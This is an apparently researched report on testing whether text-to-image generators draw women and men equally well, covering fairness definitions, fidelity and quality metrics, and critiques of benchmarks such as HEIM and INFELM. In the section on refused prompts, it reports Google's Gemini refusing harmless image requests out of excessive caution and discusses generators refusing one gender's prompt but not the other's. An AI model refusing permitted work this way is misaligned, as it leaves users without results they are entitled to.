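# Equal performance across genders as a test of bias in text-to-image models

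## What it means for an image generator to perform equally well

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL-E, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Performance parity requires the model to perform equally well whichever gender the prompt concerns, both in prompt fidelity (how far the image shows what the prompt asked for) and in output quality (how realistic, clear or well made the image is). This differs from the usual test of whether a model treats men and women alike, in which researchers request "a surgeon" or "a nurse" many times and count how many of the pictures show women.

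Most of the research counts how often each gender appears in the images. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, 32 of which dealt with gender. Of those, 23 studied occupations and only two compared image quality. Counting requires neutral prompts, which mention a person without naming a gender, while testing performance parity requires gender-explicit prompts, normally in pairs that differ only in gender, such as "a female surgeon" and "a male surgeon".

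### From prompt to picture

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the three-part design that most current models share. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that phrases with related meanings lie close together. The generating network then starts from random noise and, guided by the embeddings, removes it step by step until an image remains. The network works on a compressed version of the image to save computation, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. A group can fare worse at any of these stages, though the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

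Developers usually take a text encoder already trained on material from the internet and leave it unchanged, so its associations pass into every picture. In *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) found that the embedding of "nurse" lies closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". When a prompt doesn't specify gender, this makes the model more likely to draw a woman. It may also make the model worse at drawing "a male nurse", but similarity between embeddings cannot show whether it does.

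The generating network tends to exaggerate gender imbalances in its training images. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which women made up about 25% of the training images for "engineer" but only about 10% of the engineers that the model generated. *LightFair* (2025), a paper on repairing text encoders, also reports that in Stable Diffusion the encoder introduces a gender bias and the network amplifies it. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that the network sets the layout of a picture in its first few steps, and that a gender present in those steps tends to persist. When they switched the gender word in the prompt afterwards, as few as half the images showed the new gender.

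An edit that improves a model's representation of women can also worsen its performance. Mansi and colleagues compared methods that edit only the encoder or only the network to even out the numbers of men and women. The numbers became more even, but the share of images with no recognisable instance of the requested occupation rose sharply.

The evidence for bias in the decoder is weaker. Smith and colleagues argue that compression favours features common in the training data and may discard finer details of under-represented groups, such as particular skin tones, which the decoder then cannot restore. The closest evidence comes from *Gone With the Bits* (2025), a study of neural codecs that compress photographs of faces. It found that diffusion-based codecs severely distorted the skin type of African faces, while a codec of another design did not. This finding makes the mechanism plausible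 for image generators, but it concerns skin, not gender.

### Three notions of fairness

Smith and colleagues sort the fairness claims in this literature into three types. Demographic parity requires that groups appear in equal shares when the prompt names no group, so half the surgeons should be women regardless of the profession's actual gender makeup. Proportional representation requires that the shares match a real-world statistic, usually the makeup of the workforce. Performance parity requires equal fidelity and quality across groups, whatever their shares.

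A model might draw "a female surgeon" and "a male surgeon" equally well but draw only men for "a surgeon". If it generates a hundred pictures for each prompt, the female surgeons are recognisable as women and as surgeons, and their pictures are as sharp and plausible as the men's, so the model satisfies performance parity. But none of the hundred pictures of "a surgeon" shows a woman. Demographic parity requires fifty women, and proportional representation requires about 22 if the comparison is with the US workforce figure that *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) takes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The model fails both tests, and would still fail them if it drew women better on request.

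Real models come close to this pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues asked four generators for men and women in a range of occupations, and the requested gender appeared in 97.4% of the images from one model and 100% from the other three. When Gupta and Brown gave neutral prompts to four versions of Stable Diffusion, 97% to 100% of the programmers in the images were male, although 22% of programmers in the United States are female. Hartley and Fisher (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, got no female orthopaedic surgeons from two free generators. These studies tested different models, so the surgeon example is a composite. Earlier systems may have fitted the pattern less well. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that explicitly asking for a counter-stereotypical picture had limited effect.

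Smith and colleagues point out that a model can also reach an even gender split and still under-serve a group. For instance, half the surgeons it generates might be women, but the women might be blurred or missing their instruments.

Demographic parity and proportional representation also conflict wherever an occupation is not evenly divided between men and women. A model that draws women for 87% of its nurses matches the US figure but is 37 points above an even split. Proportional representation also requires someone to choose the statistic. Gupta and Brown compared "a cleaner" with a workforce share of 46% women, a weighted average of janitors (about 29%) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). They warn that the right reference depends on which job the word evokes. The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model draws each gender. In the tests behind *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026),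 a dataset of generated images of people, Midjourney drew a man in 82.1% of images when the neutral prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead.

Performance parity avoids the choice of statistic, because both sides of the comparison come from the same model, but it still requires deciding how large a gap is tolerable. According to Smith and colleagues, most studies implicitly aim for a gap of zero and don't specify a maximum gap that would count as fair.

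### From equal error rates to equal images

The idea is older than image generators. Researchers first applied it to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and asked that errors fall equally on all groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave it an influential form. Let A be the protected group, Y the true outcome (say, whether a borrower will repay) and Ŷ the prediction. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if

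Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

Among people who would repay, both groups then have the same chance of getting a loan, and among people who would default, both have the same chance of getting one by mistake. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only the first of these. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), which also calls the stronger condition "error rate balance", gives an example of a classifier that fails it. The classifier approves 70% of the deserving cases in one group and 40% in the other, and wrongly approves 20% of the undeserving cases in the first group and 40% in the second.

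Hardt and colleagues meant their criterion to replace demographic parity, to which they had two objections. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. And where repayment rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity. The first objection also applies to images, as the blurred women surgeons show, but the second does not, at least not directly, because "a surgeon" has no true gender for a model to predict.

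*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) compared the error rates of three commercial systems that label faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Existing test sets were poorly suited to revealing this gap. In one, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the subjects, so a system could often mislabel them and still get a high overall score.

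Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, applied equal error rates to programs that produce images. They studied super-resolution, which reconstructs a sharp picture from a blurred one, after a well-known system had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. They require that each group have the same chance of being reconstructed as that group, so that women are reconstructed as women at the same rate as everyone else is reconstructed as something other than a woman. They call this "representation demographic parity", although it is an equal-error condition. A program can fail it by always picking the likelier group. For example, if 80% of the pictures are of dogs and 20% are of cats, and a picture of a cat is at most twice as likely as a picture of a dog to produce any given blurred image, then the probability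 of a dog is always at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or two thirds, and such a program never draws a cat. When Jalal and colleagues ran the well-known system on a mixture like this, it turned 80% of the cats into dogs and 2% of the dogs into cats.

They also proved that if one group forms a majority and the blurred inputs can be mistaken for those of other groups, no program can both equalise the error rates and reproduce the true shares of the groups. The proof depends on that ambiguity, which is absent when a prompt states the gender. A neutral prompt is a separate request, so the theorem does not rule out a text-to-image model that draws men and women equally well when asked for either, and in whatever shares one prefers when the prompt is neutral.

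The output of a super-resolution model can be checked against an original image, but the output of a text-to-image model can be checked only against the prompt. Countless different pictures would satisfy "a female surgeon in an operating theatre". A picture can show the wrong gender, but otherwise how well it matches the prompt is a matter of degree. Human raters can score the match, or a program such as CLIPScore can, by comparing the prompt and image as encoded by the model CLIP. "Equally well" therefore means equally well by some chosen score. If the prompt is gender-neutral, even the gender has no right answer, so performance parity has no bearing on the hundred male surgeons.

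A generated person also has no gender identity, so an audit can record only perceived gender, which is the gender that a human rater or a classifier infers from the image. Buolamwini and Gebru also worked with perceived gender, since they labelled their parliamentarians by name, title and appearance, but each photograph showed a real person who could have corrected the label. Hartley and Fisher had no such person to ask when they sorted 1,200 generated images of doctors by physical features. They could not classify 25 of the images, including faces behind surgical masks and heads drawn as skull X-rays. One drawback of relying on perceived gender is a narrow set of categories. Wan and colleagues found that only six of 36 papers looked beyond men and women. Another is that a classifier can misread the image. If it misclassified darker-skinned women as often as the worst system in *Gender Shades*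 did, a generator that drew them faithfully would appear to fail.

### Depicted people, users and third parties

Jalal and colleagues could treat the user and the person in the picture as the same person, since they imagined people submitting blurred photographs of themselves. With text-to-image models, they can be different people. Suppose a hospital's press officer, a man, asks for a picture of a female surgeon for a recruitment leaflet and gets a poor one. The picture depicts women surgeons badly, and the press officer, as the user, has wasted his time. A sixth-former who reads the leaflet is a third party, and may draw conclusions from the picture about who becomes a surgeon.

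Tests do not always distinguish the people shown in an image from the people who write the prompts. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) evaluated 26 models on a benchmark called HEIM and defined fairness as the absence of performance disparities across social groups. To measure it, they took captions from a standard collection of photographs, either swapped the gender terms or put the caption into African American dialect, and recorded how the scores changed. Swapping "man" for "woman" changes who is in the picture, while changing the dialect keeps the scene the same and imitates a different author. HEIM counts both as fairness, but the gender swap cannot show whether women who use a model get worse results than men who use it. Testing that would require collecting prompts written by women and men.

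Neither test measures harm to third parties. Hartley and Fisher worry about medical students, who may infer from generated images which specialties are meant for them, and about members of the public who see such images in the media. Wan and colleagues raise the graver possibility that police might use a generator to sketch suspects and that a skewed image could contribute to a false conviction. A score that compares the image with the prompt would not capture these harms, because they depend on who sees the image and what they do with it.

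### Bias and fairness as terms

Researchers use "bias" and "fairness" inconsistently. Lee and colleagues use "fairness" for differences in performance between groups and "bias" for skewed demographic representation. Wan and colleagues list the same work under gender bias, as bias in image quality. Smith and colleagues also class it as a study of bias, because they think a fairness claim needs a defended ideal and a rule for deciding when a model has met it. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, distinguish bias in which a neutral context leads to one gender from bias in which a named gender changes the context, and they put measures of fidelity and quality in a separate class. So when Lee and colleagues report that a small model called minDALL-E does well on bias, they are describing the demographic representation in its images, not whether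 it draws women as well as men.

In the rest of this report, a gap is any measured difference between groups, and a bias is a systematic gap. For each bias, the report states whether it concerns who appears, fidelity, quality or how people are depicted. The report calls a model fair only under a named notion of fairness and within a stated tolerance band. Discrimination is a legal concept, and a gap may or may not amount to it.

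## How prompt fidelity is compared across genders

To compare prompt fidelity across genders, a tester writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for a woman or a man, generates many images for each prompt, scores every image against its prompt, and compares how often the requests for women and for men succeed. A choice at any of these steps can change whether the test finds bias.

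### Prompt pairs and images

A template is the simplest way to ensure that the two prompts in a pair differ only in gender. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "a photo of a man who works as" one of 83 occupations, then the same prompt with a woman. To get more varied scenes for *HRS-Bench*, a benchmark of 13 skills, Bakr, Sun and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-3.5 write sentences about people and random objects, then replaced the neutral words with gendered ones. In one pair, men or women ride skateboards while eating bananas. For HEIM, Lee and colleagues altered captions from MS-COCO, which describe photographs of common objects. A template lets the tester pick occupations with strong gender associations. Captions are closer to ordinary requests, but many describe scenes where there is little reason to expect a gap, such as someone waiting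 for a bus.

The choice of gender word also affects the comparison. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that "man", "gentleman" and "boy" have different connotations. A pair such as "a lady doctor" and "a male doctor" would change the tone along with the gender. Testers can reduce this risk by using matching words and repeating the test with several wordings.

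Each image starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture every time, and one picture is weak evidence of how reliably a model follows the prompt. Zhao and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, while Lian and colleagues generated 100. One wrong image changes a prompt's failure rate by ten percentage points in a set of ten, but by only one point in a set of 100. Both prompts in a pair also need the same settings, and ideally the same starting noise, so that the gender word is the only systematic difference.

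### Scoring an image

CLIPScore is the cheapest measure. The model CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images, and its training places matching texts and images close together. If e(T) is the embedding of the prompt and e(I) the embedding of the image, then

CLIPScore(T, I) = w × max(cos(e(T), e(I)), 0),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and w is a scaling constant. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With w set to 100, Stable Diffusion v2.1 averaged 32.8 on the gender-explicit prompts that Lian and colleagues wrote.

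CLIPScore gives one number for the whole prompt, so a clear picture of a man in surgical scrubs may score well for "a female surgeon" because it matches most of the description. Bakr and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP cannot distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP's own gender associations can also create or hide a gap between genders. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between CLIPScore and human ratings of prompt fidelity, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

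For those human ratings, at least five people looked at each image and judged how well it matched the description, on a scale from 1 to 5. A group's score is the average over its images:

R(g) = (sum of the ratings for images of group g) / (number of those ratings).

People can recognise that a surgeon without instruments is a worse failure than a surgeon in the wrong colour of scrubs. But their ratings do not show which part of the image was wrong, so a drop from 4.2 to 4.0 could come from errors in the gender, the occupation or the background.

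Question-answering checks separate these parts. The tester turns the prompt into questions, puts them to a model that can answer questions about images, and calculates

QA(I) = (number of answers that agree with the prompt) / (number of questions).

For the prompt "a female surgeon in an operating theatre", the questions might be whether the person is a woman, whether the person is a surgeon and whether the setting is an operating theatre. An image of a male surgeon in an operating theatre scores two thirds, and so does an image of a female surgeon in a car park. The individual answers are therefore needed to tell whether the model got the gender or the setting wrong.

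Bakr and colleagues devised a related score that works in the opposite direction. A captioning model describes each image several times, and a program compares the descriptions with the prompt and with paraphrases of it. The score for a prompt is

A = (1/N) × Σᵢ max over j, k of S(Cᵢⱼ, Pₖ),

where N is the number of images, Cᵢⱼ is the j-th caption of image i, Pₖ is the prompt or one of its paraphrases, and S measures how many word sequences two texts share. This catches some errors of composition that CLIPScore misses. It is less suited to gender, because "a man riding a skateboard" and "a woman riding a skateboard" differ by one word, and an image of the wrong gender can keep much of its score.

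The mismatch rate looks at gender alone:

M(g) = (images requested as gender g but perceived as another gender) / (images requested as gender g).

Zhao and colleagues obtained the perceived gender by asking BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, "Does the person look like a male or a female?" The mismatch rate, which is how often the perceived gender differs from the one in the prompt, is easy to interpret but covers only part of fidelity. An image of a woman standing in an empty room counts as a success for "a female surgeon", so a complete test also needs a score for the rest of the prompt.

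### The size of a gap

Suppose a model receives equal numbers of requests for women and for men, and draws the wrong gender in 4% of the images that should show women and 1% of those that should show men. There are several correct ways to express this result.

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mismatch rates | 4% − 1% | 3 percentage points |
| Ratio of mismatch rates | 4% / 1% | 4 |
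| Ratio of success rates | 96% / 99% | 0.97 |
| Worst group | the larger of 4% and 1% | 4% |
| Overall mismatch rate | (4% + 1%) / 2 | 2.5% |

The difference in mismatch rates gives the extra failures per hundred requests, which is what someone who needs pictures of women would notice. The ratio of mismatch rates makes the same gap look large, and it would also be 4 if the rates were 0.04% and 0.01%. The ratio of success rates makes the gap look negligible. Anyone setting a tolerance band therefore has to specify which of these measures it applies to. If the lower rate must be at least four fifths of the higher, this model passes when success rates are compared (0.97) and fails when mismatch rates are compared (0.25).

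The worst-group form measures performance on whichever gender the model draws less accurately. Differences and ratios can improve just because the model gets worse at drawing the other gender. A model that ignored the gender word and drew men and women at random with equal probability would fail half the prompts for each gender. Its difference would be 0 and its ratio 1, even though it would be useless to anyone who asked specifically for a man or a woman.

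Published formulas combine these elements in various ways. For two groups, the fairness score in *HRS-Bench* is

F = 100 × |A(f) − A(m)| / max(A(f), A(m)),

where A(f) and A(m) are the fidelity scores for women and men. It is the difference as a percentage of the better score, and 0 is ideal. If A is the success rate, the model in the example scores 100 × 3/99, or about 3.0. With more than two groups, the formula averages over all pairs of groups.

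Zhao and colleagues report a composite mismatch rate,

M(c) = √(M(o)² + (M(f) − M(m))²),

where M(o) is the overall mismatch rate. The example gives √(2.5² + 3²), or about 3.9%. The composite penalises the model that draws genders at random, which would score 50%. But it mixes fairness with general competence. A model that fails both genders 5% of the time scores 5%, and so does a model that fails one gender 5% of the time and the other 1%.

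Both formulas also leave out whether women or men fared worse. Publishing the two mismatch rates avoids this problem and lets readers calculate either measure.

### The benchmarks of 2023

The two large benchmarks of 2023 found little evidence of a gender gap in fidelity, but neither was well designed to detect one. In HEIM, human-rated fidelity fell for around half of the 26 models when Lee and colleagues changed the gender terms or the dialect of the captions. Chance differences between batches of images would lower the scores of about half the models even if these changes had no effect. Typing errors in the captions also lowered the scores of about half.

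The size of the drops would be more informative. The largest that Lee and colleagues mention is 0.25 points on the five-point scale, for Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion retrained on art. That drop followed the change to African American dialect, not a change of gender. DALL-E mini had the smallest gap on both tests, and models retrained on specialised images were generally more sensitive to the changes. Translating the captions into Hindi lowered DALL-E 2's score from 4.44 by 2.64 points, so the ratings could reflect a serious failure.

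HEIM also compares gender-swapped captions with the originals, rather than women with men. If the original captions include both genders and the swap works in both directions, a model that draws women worse than men will lose points when "man" becomes "woman" and gain them when "woman" becomes "man", so the average change could be close to zero. Scoring each direction separately would keep the gains and losses from canceling out.

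Bakr and colleagues tested nine models on prompts about men and prompts about women, and on different styles, such as animation or rainy weather. They define fairness as the disparity in performance between subgroups. The largest disparity was 3.5%, for CogView 2, and they concluded that the difference between subgroups was negligible and "the models are fair".

A gap near zero on this formula is reassuring only when the scores being compared are high, because a model can also get a small gap by doing badly on every prompt. On the benchmark's tests of spatial relations, sizes and colours, all the models scored close to zero on the medium and hard prompts. Bakr and colleagues left three models out of their separate measure of gender balance because the models drew faces poorly or, for GLIDE, because its training had excluded people. The fairness formula has no such safeguard, so a model that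 cannot draw people will look fair because it fails prompts about men and women to much the same degree.

HEIM covered models available in July 2023, and the systems in *HRS-Bench* are at least as old. Both benchmarks remain useful as examples of method, but their findings are weak evidence about the generators people use today.

### Mismatch rates in later tests

Later studies have relied more on mismatch rates. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by TikTok researchers, tested nine models with 246 prompts and 100 images per prompt. Some prompts named a gender or an ethnic group, such as "a female lawyer" or "a black CEO", and classifiers checked whether the images showed what the prompt named.

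| Model | Gender error | Skin-tone error |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Lightning | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| RealisticVision v5.1 | 1.5% | 69.7% |
| DALL-E 3 | 1.9% | 48.6% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 2.7% | 70.8% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 2.8% | 70.9% |
| Openjourney v4 | 3.2% | 68.4% |
| RealisticVision v6.0 | 6.4% | 74.8% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 6.8% | 67.9% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the much larger skin-tone errors to training captions that describe skin tone wrongly or not at all. Their measurement method may also have contributed. Their example prompts name ethnic groups, but the classifier labels skin by shade, so someone had to decide which shades count as correct for "an Asian firefighter". Gender requires no such decision because the prompt and the classifier use the same two categories. Still, the comparison shows that a model can be reliable on gender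 and unreliable on another characteristic, so a good result for gender cannot replace a test of skin tone.

*INFELM* bases its decision rule on the four-fifths rule, under which two groups differ substantially if one group's rate is less than 80% of the other's. For fidelity, Jin and colleagues extend the rule to require that at least 80% of the images be accurate, which means an error below 0.2. All nine models pass on gender but fail on skin tone.

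This rule limits the overall error in perceived gender, not the gap between women and men. If half of the gender prompts name women, a model could draw women wrongly 39% of the time, never fail on men, and still pass with an overall error of 19.5%. When the two groups are the same size, the gap can be anything from zero to twice the overall error. Stable Diffusion v2.1, with an error of 6.8%, could therefore have a gap of up to 13.6 percentage points, while SDXL Lightning, with an error of 0.2%, could have a gap of at most 0.4 points.

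*Bias Is a Subspace* comes closer to a direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues report the overall mismatch rate and the absolute gap between women and men for two models, SDXL (a larger version of Stable Diffusion) and CoDi. Their figures for the unmodified models are identical to those Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) published a year earlier in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, so the two papers supply only one measurement.

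The overall rate was 2.35% for SDXL, with a gap of 3.87 points, and 5.54% for CoDi, with a gap of 3.94 points. Zhao and colleagues do not give separate rates for women and men or state which gender fared worse. If the same gender fared worse in every run, its rate is the overall rate plus half the gap, and the other's is the overall rate minus half the gap. The table gives these estimates for the unmodified models and for two of the debiasing methods that Jung and colleagues tested.

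| Model | Overall | Gap | Better-served gender | Worse-served gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2.35% | 3.87 points | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| CoDi | 5.54% | 3.94 points | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| CoDi with SFID | 2.59% | 4.70 points | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| SDXL with DeAR | 44.64% | 89.28 points | 0% | 89.3% |

For the unmodified models, these estimates are the widest separation that the published averages allow. Jung and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs, each with 83 images of each gender if there was one image per prompt. Because the gaps are absolute values, chance differences in individual runs raise the average instead of cancelling out. At these failure rates, chance alone would produce an average gap of slightly under two points for SDXL and slightly under three for CoDi, even if the models treated both genders identically. SDXL's gap of 3.87 is about twice its chance level. CoDi's gap of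 3.94 is closer to its chance level, so it is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment.

The debiasing results show how much the choice of comparison matters. SFID, Jung and colleagues' method, finds the parts of an embedding that best predict gender. In the version shown in the table, it replaces them with values typical of the gender the prompt requested. With CoDi, this more than halved the overall mismatch rate, and on the estimate above the rate fell for both genders. The worst-group rate fell from 7.5% to 4.9%, but the difference between genders rose from 3.9 to 4.7 points and the ratio from about 2 to about 20. Fairness would therefore have worsened if judged by the gap but improved if judged by the worst-group rate. The change in the gap is within the variation between runs, but the two measures would still conflict if it were exact.

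Two methods that aim at fairer representation, DeAR and Prompt-Debias, made SDXL much worse at following prompts that specify a gender. With DeAR, which is meant to remove gender information, SDXL drew almost only one gender. It never failed on prompts for that gender but failed on 89% of prompts for the other, so the overall mismatch rate was half the gap between the two. With Prompt-Debias, the overall mismatch rate was 42.5%, close to the 50% expected of a model that ignores the gender word.

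### Four low scores for men

By contrast, Lian and colleagues' results seem to show worse performance for men. They gave Stable Diffusion v2.1 one gender-explicit prompt for each of 34 occupations and ranked the prompts by CLIPScore. The five lowest-scoring prompts were for a male electrical engineer, a female photographer, a male professor, a male dentist and a male football player.

Four out of five is not very surprising. For each occupation, Lian and colleagues named only the gender that the model already favoured, because they wanted to know whether debiasing would damage those requests. As a result, 20 of the 34 prompts name men, and a random draw of five would include four or five about men roughly 30% of the time.

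The design also does not separate the effect of gender from that of occupation. No prompt asked for a female electrical engineer, so the male one has no direct comparison. Some occupations may score low for either gender because they are hard to recognise in a photograph; for example, a professor has no uniform, and "football player" can mean two different sports.

The word "male" may itself lower the score. People seldom write "male professor" in a caption if they already expect professors to be men, so CLIP's training data may include few photographs with that wording. CLIP could then give an accurate picture of a male professor a low score. Lian and colleagues do not explain the low score, but a tester could check this explanation by scoring the same pictures against "a photo of a professor". If the low score disappeared, the wording would be the cause.

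Some of the images really did show the wrong gender. Three people checked 100 images for each of the five prompts and found the requested gender in 75.4% of them, which leaves about 123 failures in 500. That failure rate is high for prompts that request the gender the model already favours. But these were the five lowest-scoring prompts, so the rate does not represent the model as a whole, and Lian and colleagues do not break it down by prompt. The evidence shows that a model can fail on requests that agree with its defaults, but not that the model follows prompts about men less well than prompts about women.

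Two fidelity scores also gave very different results in the same study. Lian and colleagues' debiasing method reduced the average CLIPScore over all 34 prompts by about a quarter, from 32.8 to 24.2. On the five prompts that people checked, the share of images with the requested gender fell only from 75.4% to 74.6%. A lower CLIPScore therefore need not mean that the model has become worse at following the gender word. The images may match the prompt less well in other ways, which the human check did not cover.

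All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier; even the 2026 study used Stable Diffusion v2.1. More recent results by Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that mismatches have become rare. Only one of their four generators made any, in 2.6% of its images, so with equal numbers of requests for men and women, its gap could be at most 5.2 percentage points. The other three made none, so their mismatch rates can't differ by gender. Images of women and men could still differ in whether the surgeon looks like a surgeon and has the right instruments, so tests of such models need to score how well images match the rest of the prompt.

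### Failures that cancel out

Even a direct comparison of women with men can miss a problem if it averages over occupations. Suppose a test asks for equal numbers of images of female mechanics, male mechanics, female nurses and male nurses. The model draws the wrong gender in 8% of images when asked for female mechanics and in 8% when asked for male nurses, and makes no other mistakes. The average error rate is then 4% for both women and men, although every mistake follows an occupational stereotype.

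| Requested occupation | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 8% | 0% | 8 points |
| Nurse | 0% | 8% | 8 points |
| Average of the rates | 4% | 4% | 0 points |

The averages are equal, so the difference is 0, the ratio is 1 and the worst-group rate is 4%. Yet the model is less reliable whenever a request goes against a stereotype. This pattern is plausible in practice, since Mansi and colleagues found that a text encoder linked nurses with women. The headline figures in HEIM, *HRS-Bench*, *INFELM* and *Bias Is a Subspace* all average over many prompts, so any of them could hide it.

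One remedy is to calculate the gap for each occupation before averaging. If f(k) and m(k) are the mismatch rates for women and men in occupation k, and there are K occupations, the usual gap is

|(1/K) × Σₖ (f(k) − m(k))|,

which is 0 in the example. Taking the absolute value inside the sum gives

(1/K) × Σₖ |f(k) − m(k)|,

which is 8 points. The second version needs far more images. With ten per prompt, as in the test by Zhao and colleagues, a rate of 8% cannot even appear, because the possible values are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. One stray error creates a gap of ten points for that occupation, and no error elsewhere can cancel it.

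A more efficient method is to group gender-explicit prompts by whether they agree with the model's default. The tester first uses neutral prompts to find which gender the model usually draws for each occupation, then compares the mismatch rate for prompts that agree with that default to the rate for prompts that oppose it. In the example, the rate is 0% for prompts that agree and 8% for prompts that oppose. Each group pools many occupations, so stray errors affect the result less. Lian and colleagues have already run half of this test, since all their gender-explicit prompts agree with the default. Adding the opposite prompt for each occupation would complete it.

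### Refused prompts

A generator can also fail by returning no image. Many commercial systems refuse some prompts or block images after generating them, and a tester who scores only the returned images will miss these failures.

Suppose a tester makes 100 requests for women and 100 for men. The model refuses 20 of the requests for women and draws the wrong gender in one of the remaining 80 images. It refuses none of the requests for men and makes one mistake. Among the images that arrive, the mismatch rates are 1.25% and 1%, which looks like parity. Among all requests, the failure rates are 21% and 1%. The second calculation describes what users experience, so the denominator should be the number of requests:

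Failure rate(g) = (refusals + mismatches) / (requests for group g).

Some refusals are justified, but a pair of prompts that differ only in gender makes the unjustified ones easy to find. If a request for a male swimmer is acceptable, so is the same request for a female swimmer, and refusing only one is a failure. Refusing both should raise the failure rate for each gender but leave the gap at zero. Testers should also publish refusals separately from mismatches, since a safety filter may cause the refusals and the image model the mismatches.

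In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini drew ethnically diverse groups where this was historically inaccurate, for example when asked for German soldiers of the Second World War. Google suspended the model's generation of images of people. It said that its tuning for diversity had affected prompts that called for no variety, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Jin and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to include fidelity in any fairness test. The controversy was mainly about ethnicity, but the same reasoning applies equally to gender. A test that scored only finished images would have missed the refusals, though it could have caught the historical errors.

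Existing benchmarks do not always count refusals this way. HEIM records how often Stable Diffusion blacks out an image and how often DALL-E 2 rejects a request, but Lee and colleagues use both figures to measure toxicity, not fairness. Lian and colleagues had no refusals, but they replaced every image on which their three annotators were unsure or disagreed, until all three agreed. This can also hide a gap. If a model often drew female engineers in helmets and goggles that obscured their faces, the replacements would remove those images from the count. An unclear image is not necessarily a failure, since the user may have wanted a surgeon in a mask, so a test should report the number of unclear images for each gender instead of replacing them.

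## How output quality is compared across genders

Output quality is separate from fidelity, which is how well an image matches its prompt. If a request for a female surgeon produces a crisp, lifelike photograph of a man in scrubs, the image has high quality but low fidelity. A picture of a woman in an operating theatre with a smeared face and seven fingers on one hand would match the prompt, but its quality would be low. A test of quality should therefore use the prompt only to sort the images by requested gender, and ignore it when scoring them.

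Some research blurs this distinction. *LightFair* defines "equalized quality" as

Q(a, c) = Q(b, c),

where c is an occupation, a and b are genders, and Q is the quality of the images generated for that gender and occupation. The definition is sound, but the paper measures Q by CLIP similarity, which is a fidelity score. The surgeon with seven fingers might do well on it.

### Ways of measuring quality

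The most direct method is to ask people how realistic the images look. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in generated images, includes such ratings. Raters found images of men the most realistic when the prompt contained no positive or negative words about appearance. The paper calls for further analysis of this result, so it is only tentative evidence that models generate more realistic images of men.

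A no-reference quality model scores an image without comparing it to a photograph. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ARNIQA, which was trained on degraded images to detect distortions. Such a model should detect a smeared face but may miss extra fingers if they are sharp. Learned aesthetic scores come from programs trained on people's ratings of other images, and they reflect the raters' tastes as well as their judgement of quality.

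FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, scores a whole set of images at once. A program called Inception V3, trained to recognise everyday objects, converts each image into 2,048 numbers, called features, which respond to shapes and textures. FID compares the features of the generated images with those of real photographs:

FID = ‖m(r) − m(g)‖² + Tr(C(r) + C(g) − 2(C(r)C(g))^½),

where r stands for the real photographs and g for the generated images. The vector m holds the average of each feature, so the first term grows when the typical generated image differs from the typical photograph. The matrix C is the covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The second term grows when the two sets differ in their variety. If the features varied independently, it would equal the sum of (s(r) − s(g))² over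 all features, where s is a feature's standard deviation. FID is zero when the averages and covariances match, and lower is better.

A hundred flawless but nearly identical portraits can get a poor FID because photographs of real people vary more. The score also depends on features the Inception network learned from images of everyday objects, so it may be unreliable for medical images.

### Computing FID for each gender

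A tester computes FID separately for each gender, comparing generated images of women with photographs of women and generated images of men with photographs of men. A difference between the two scores can come from the generator, but it can also come from the number of images or the choice of photographs.

FID is biased upwards when the sets are small. Even with a perfect generator, the average features of two finite sets would differ by chance, and a squared difference can only be positive. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compares two sets of real photographs from the same collection, whose true distance should be close to zero. With 10,000 images, the FID was still about 8.1.

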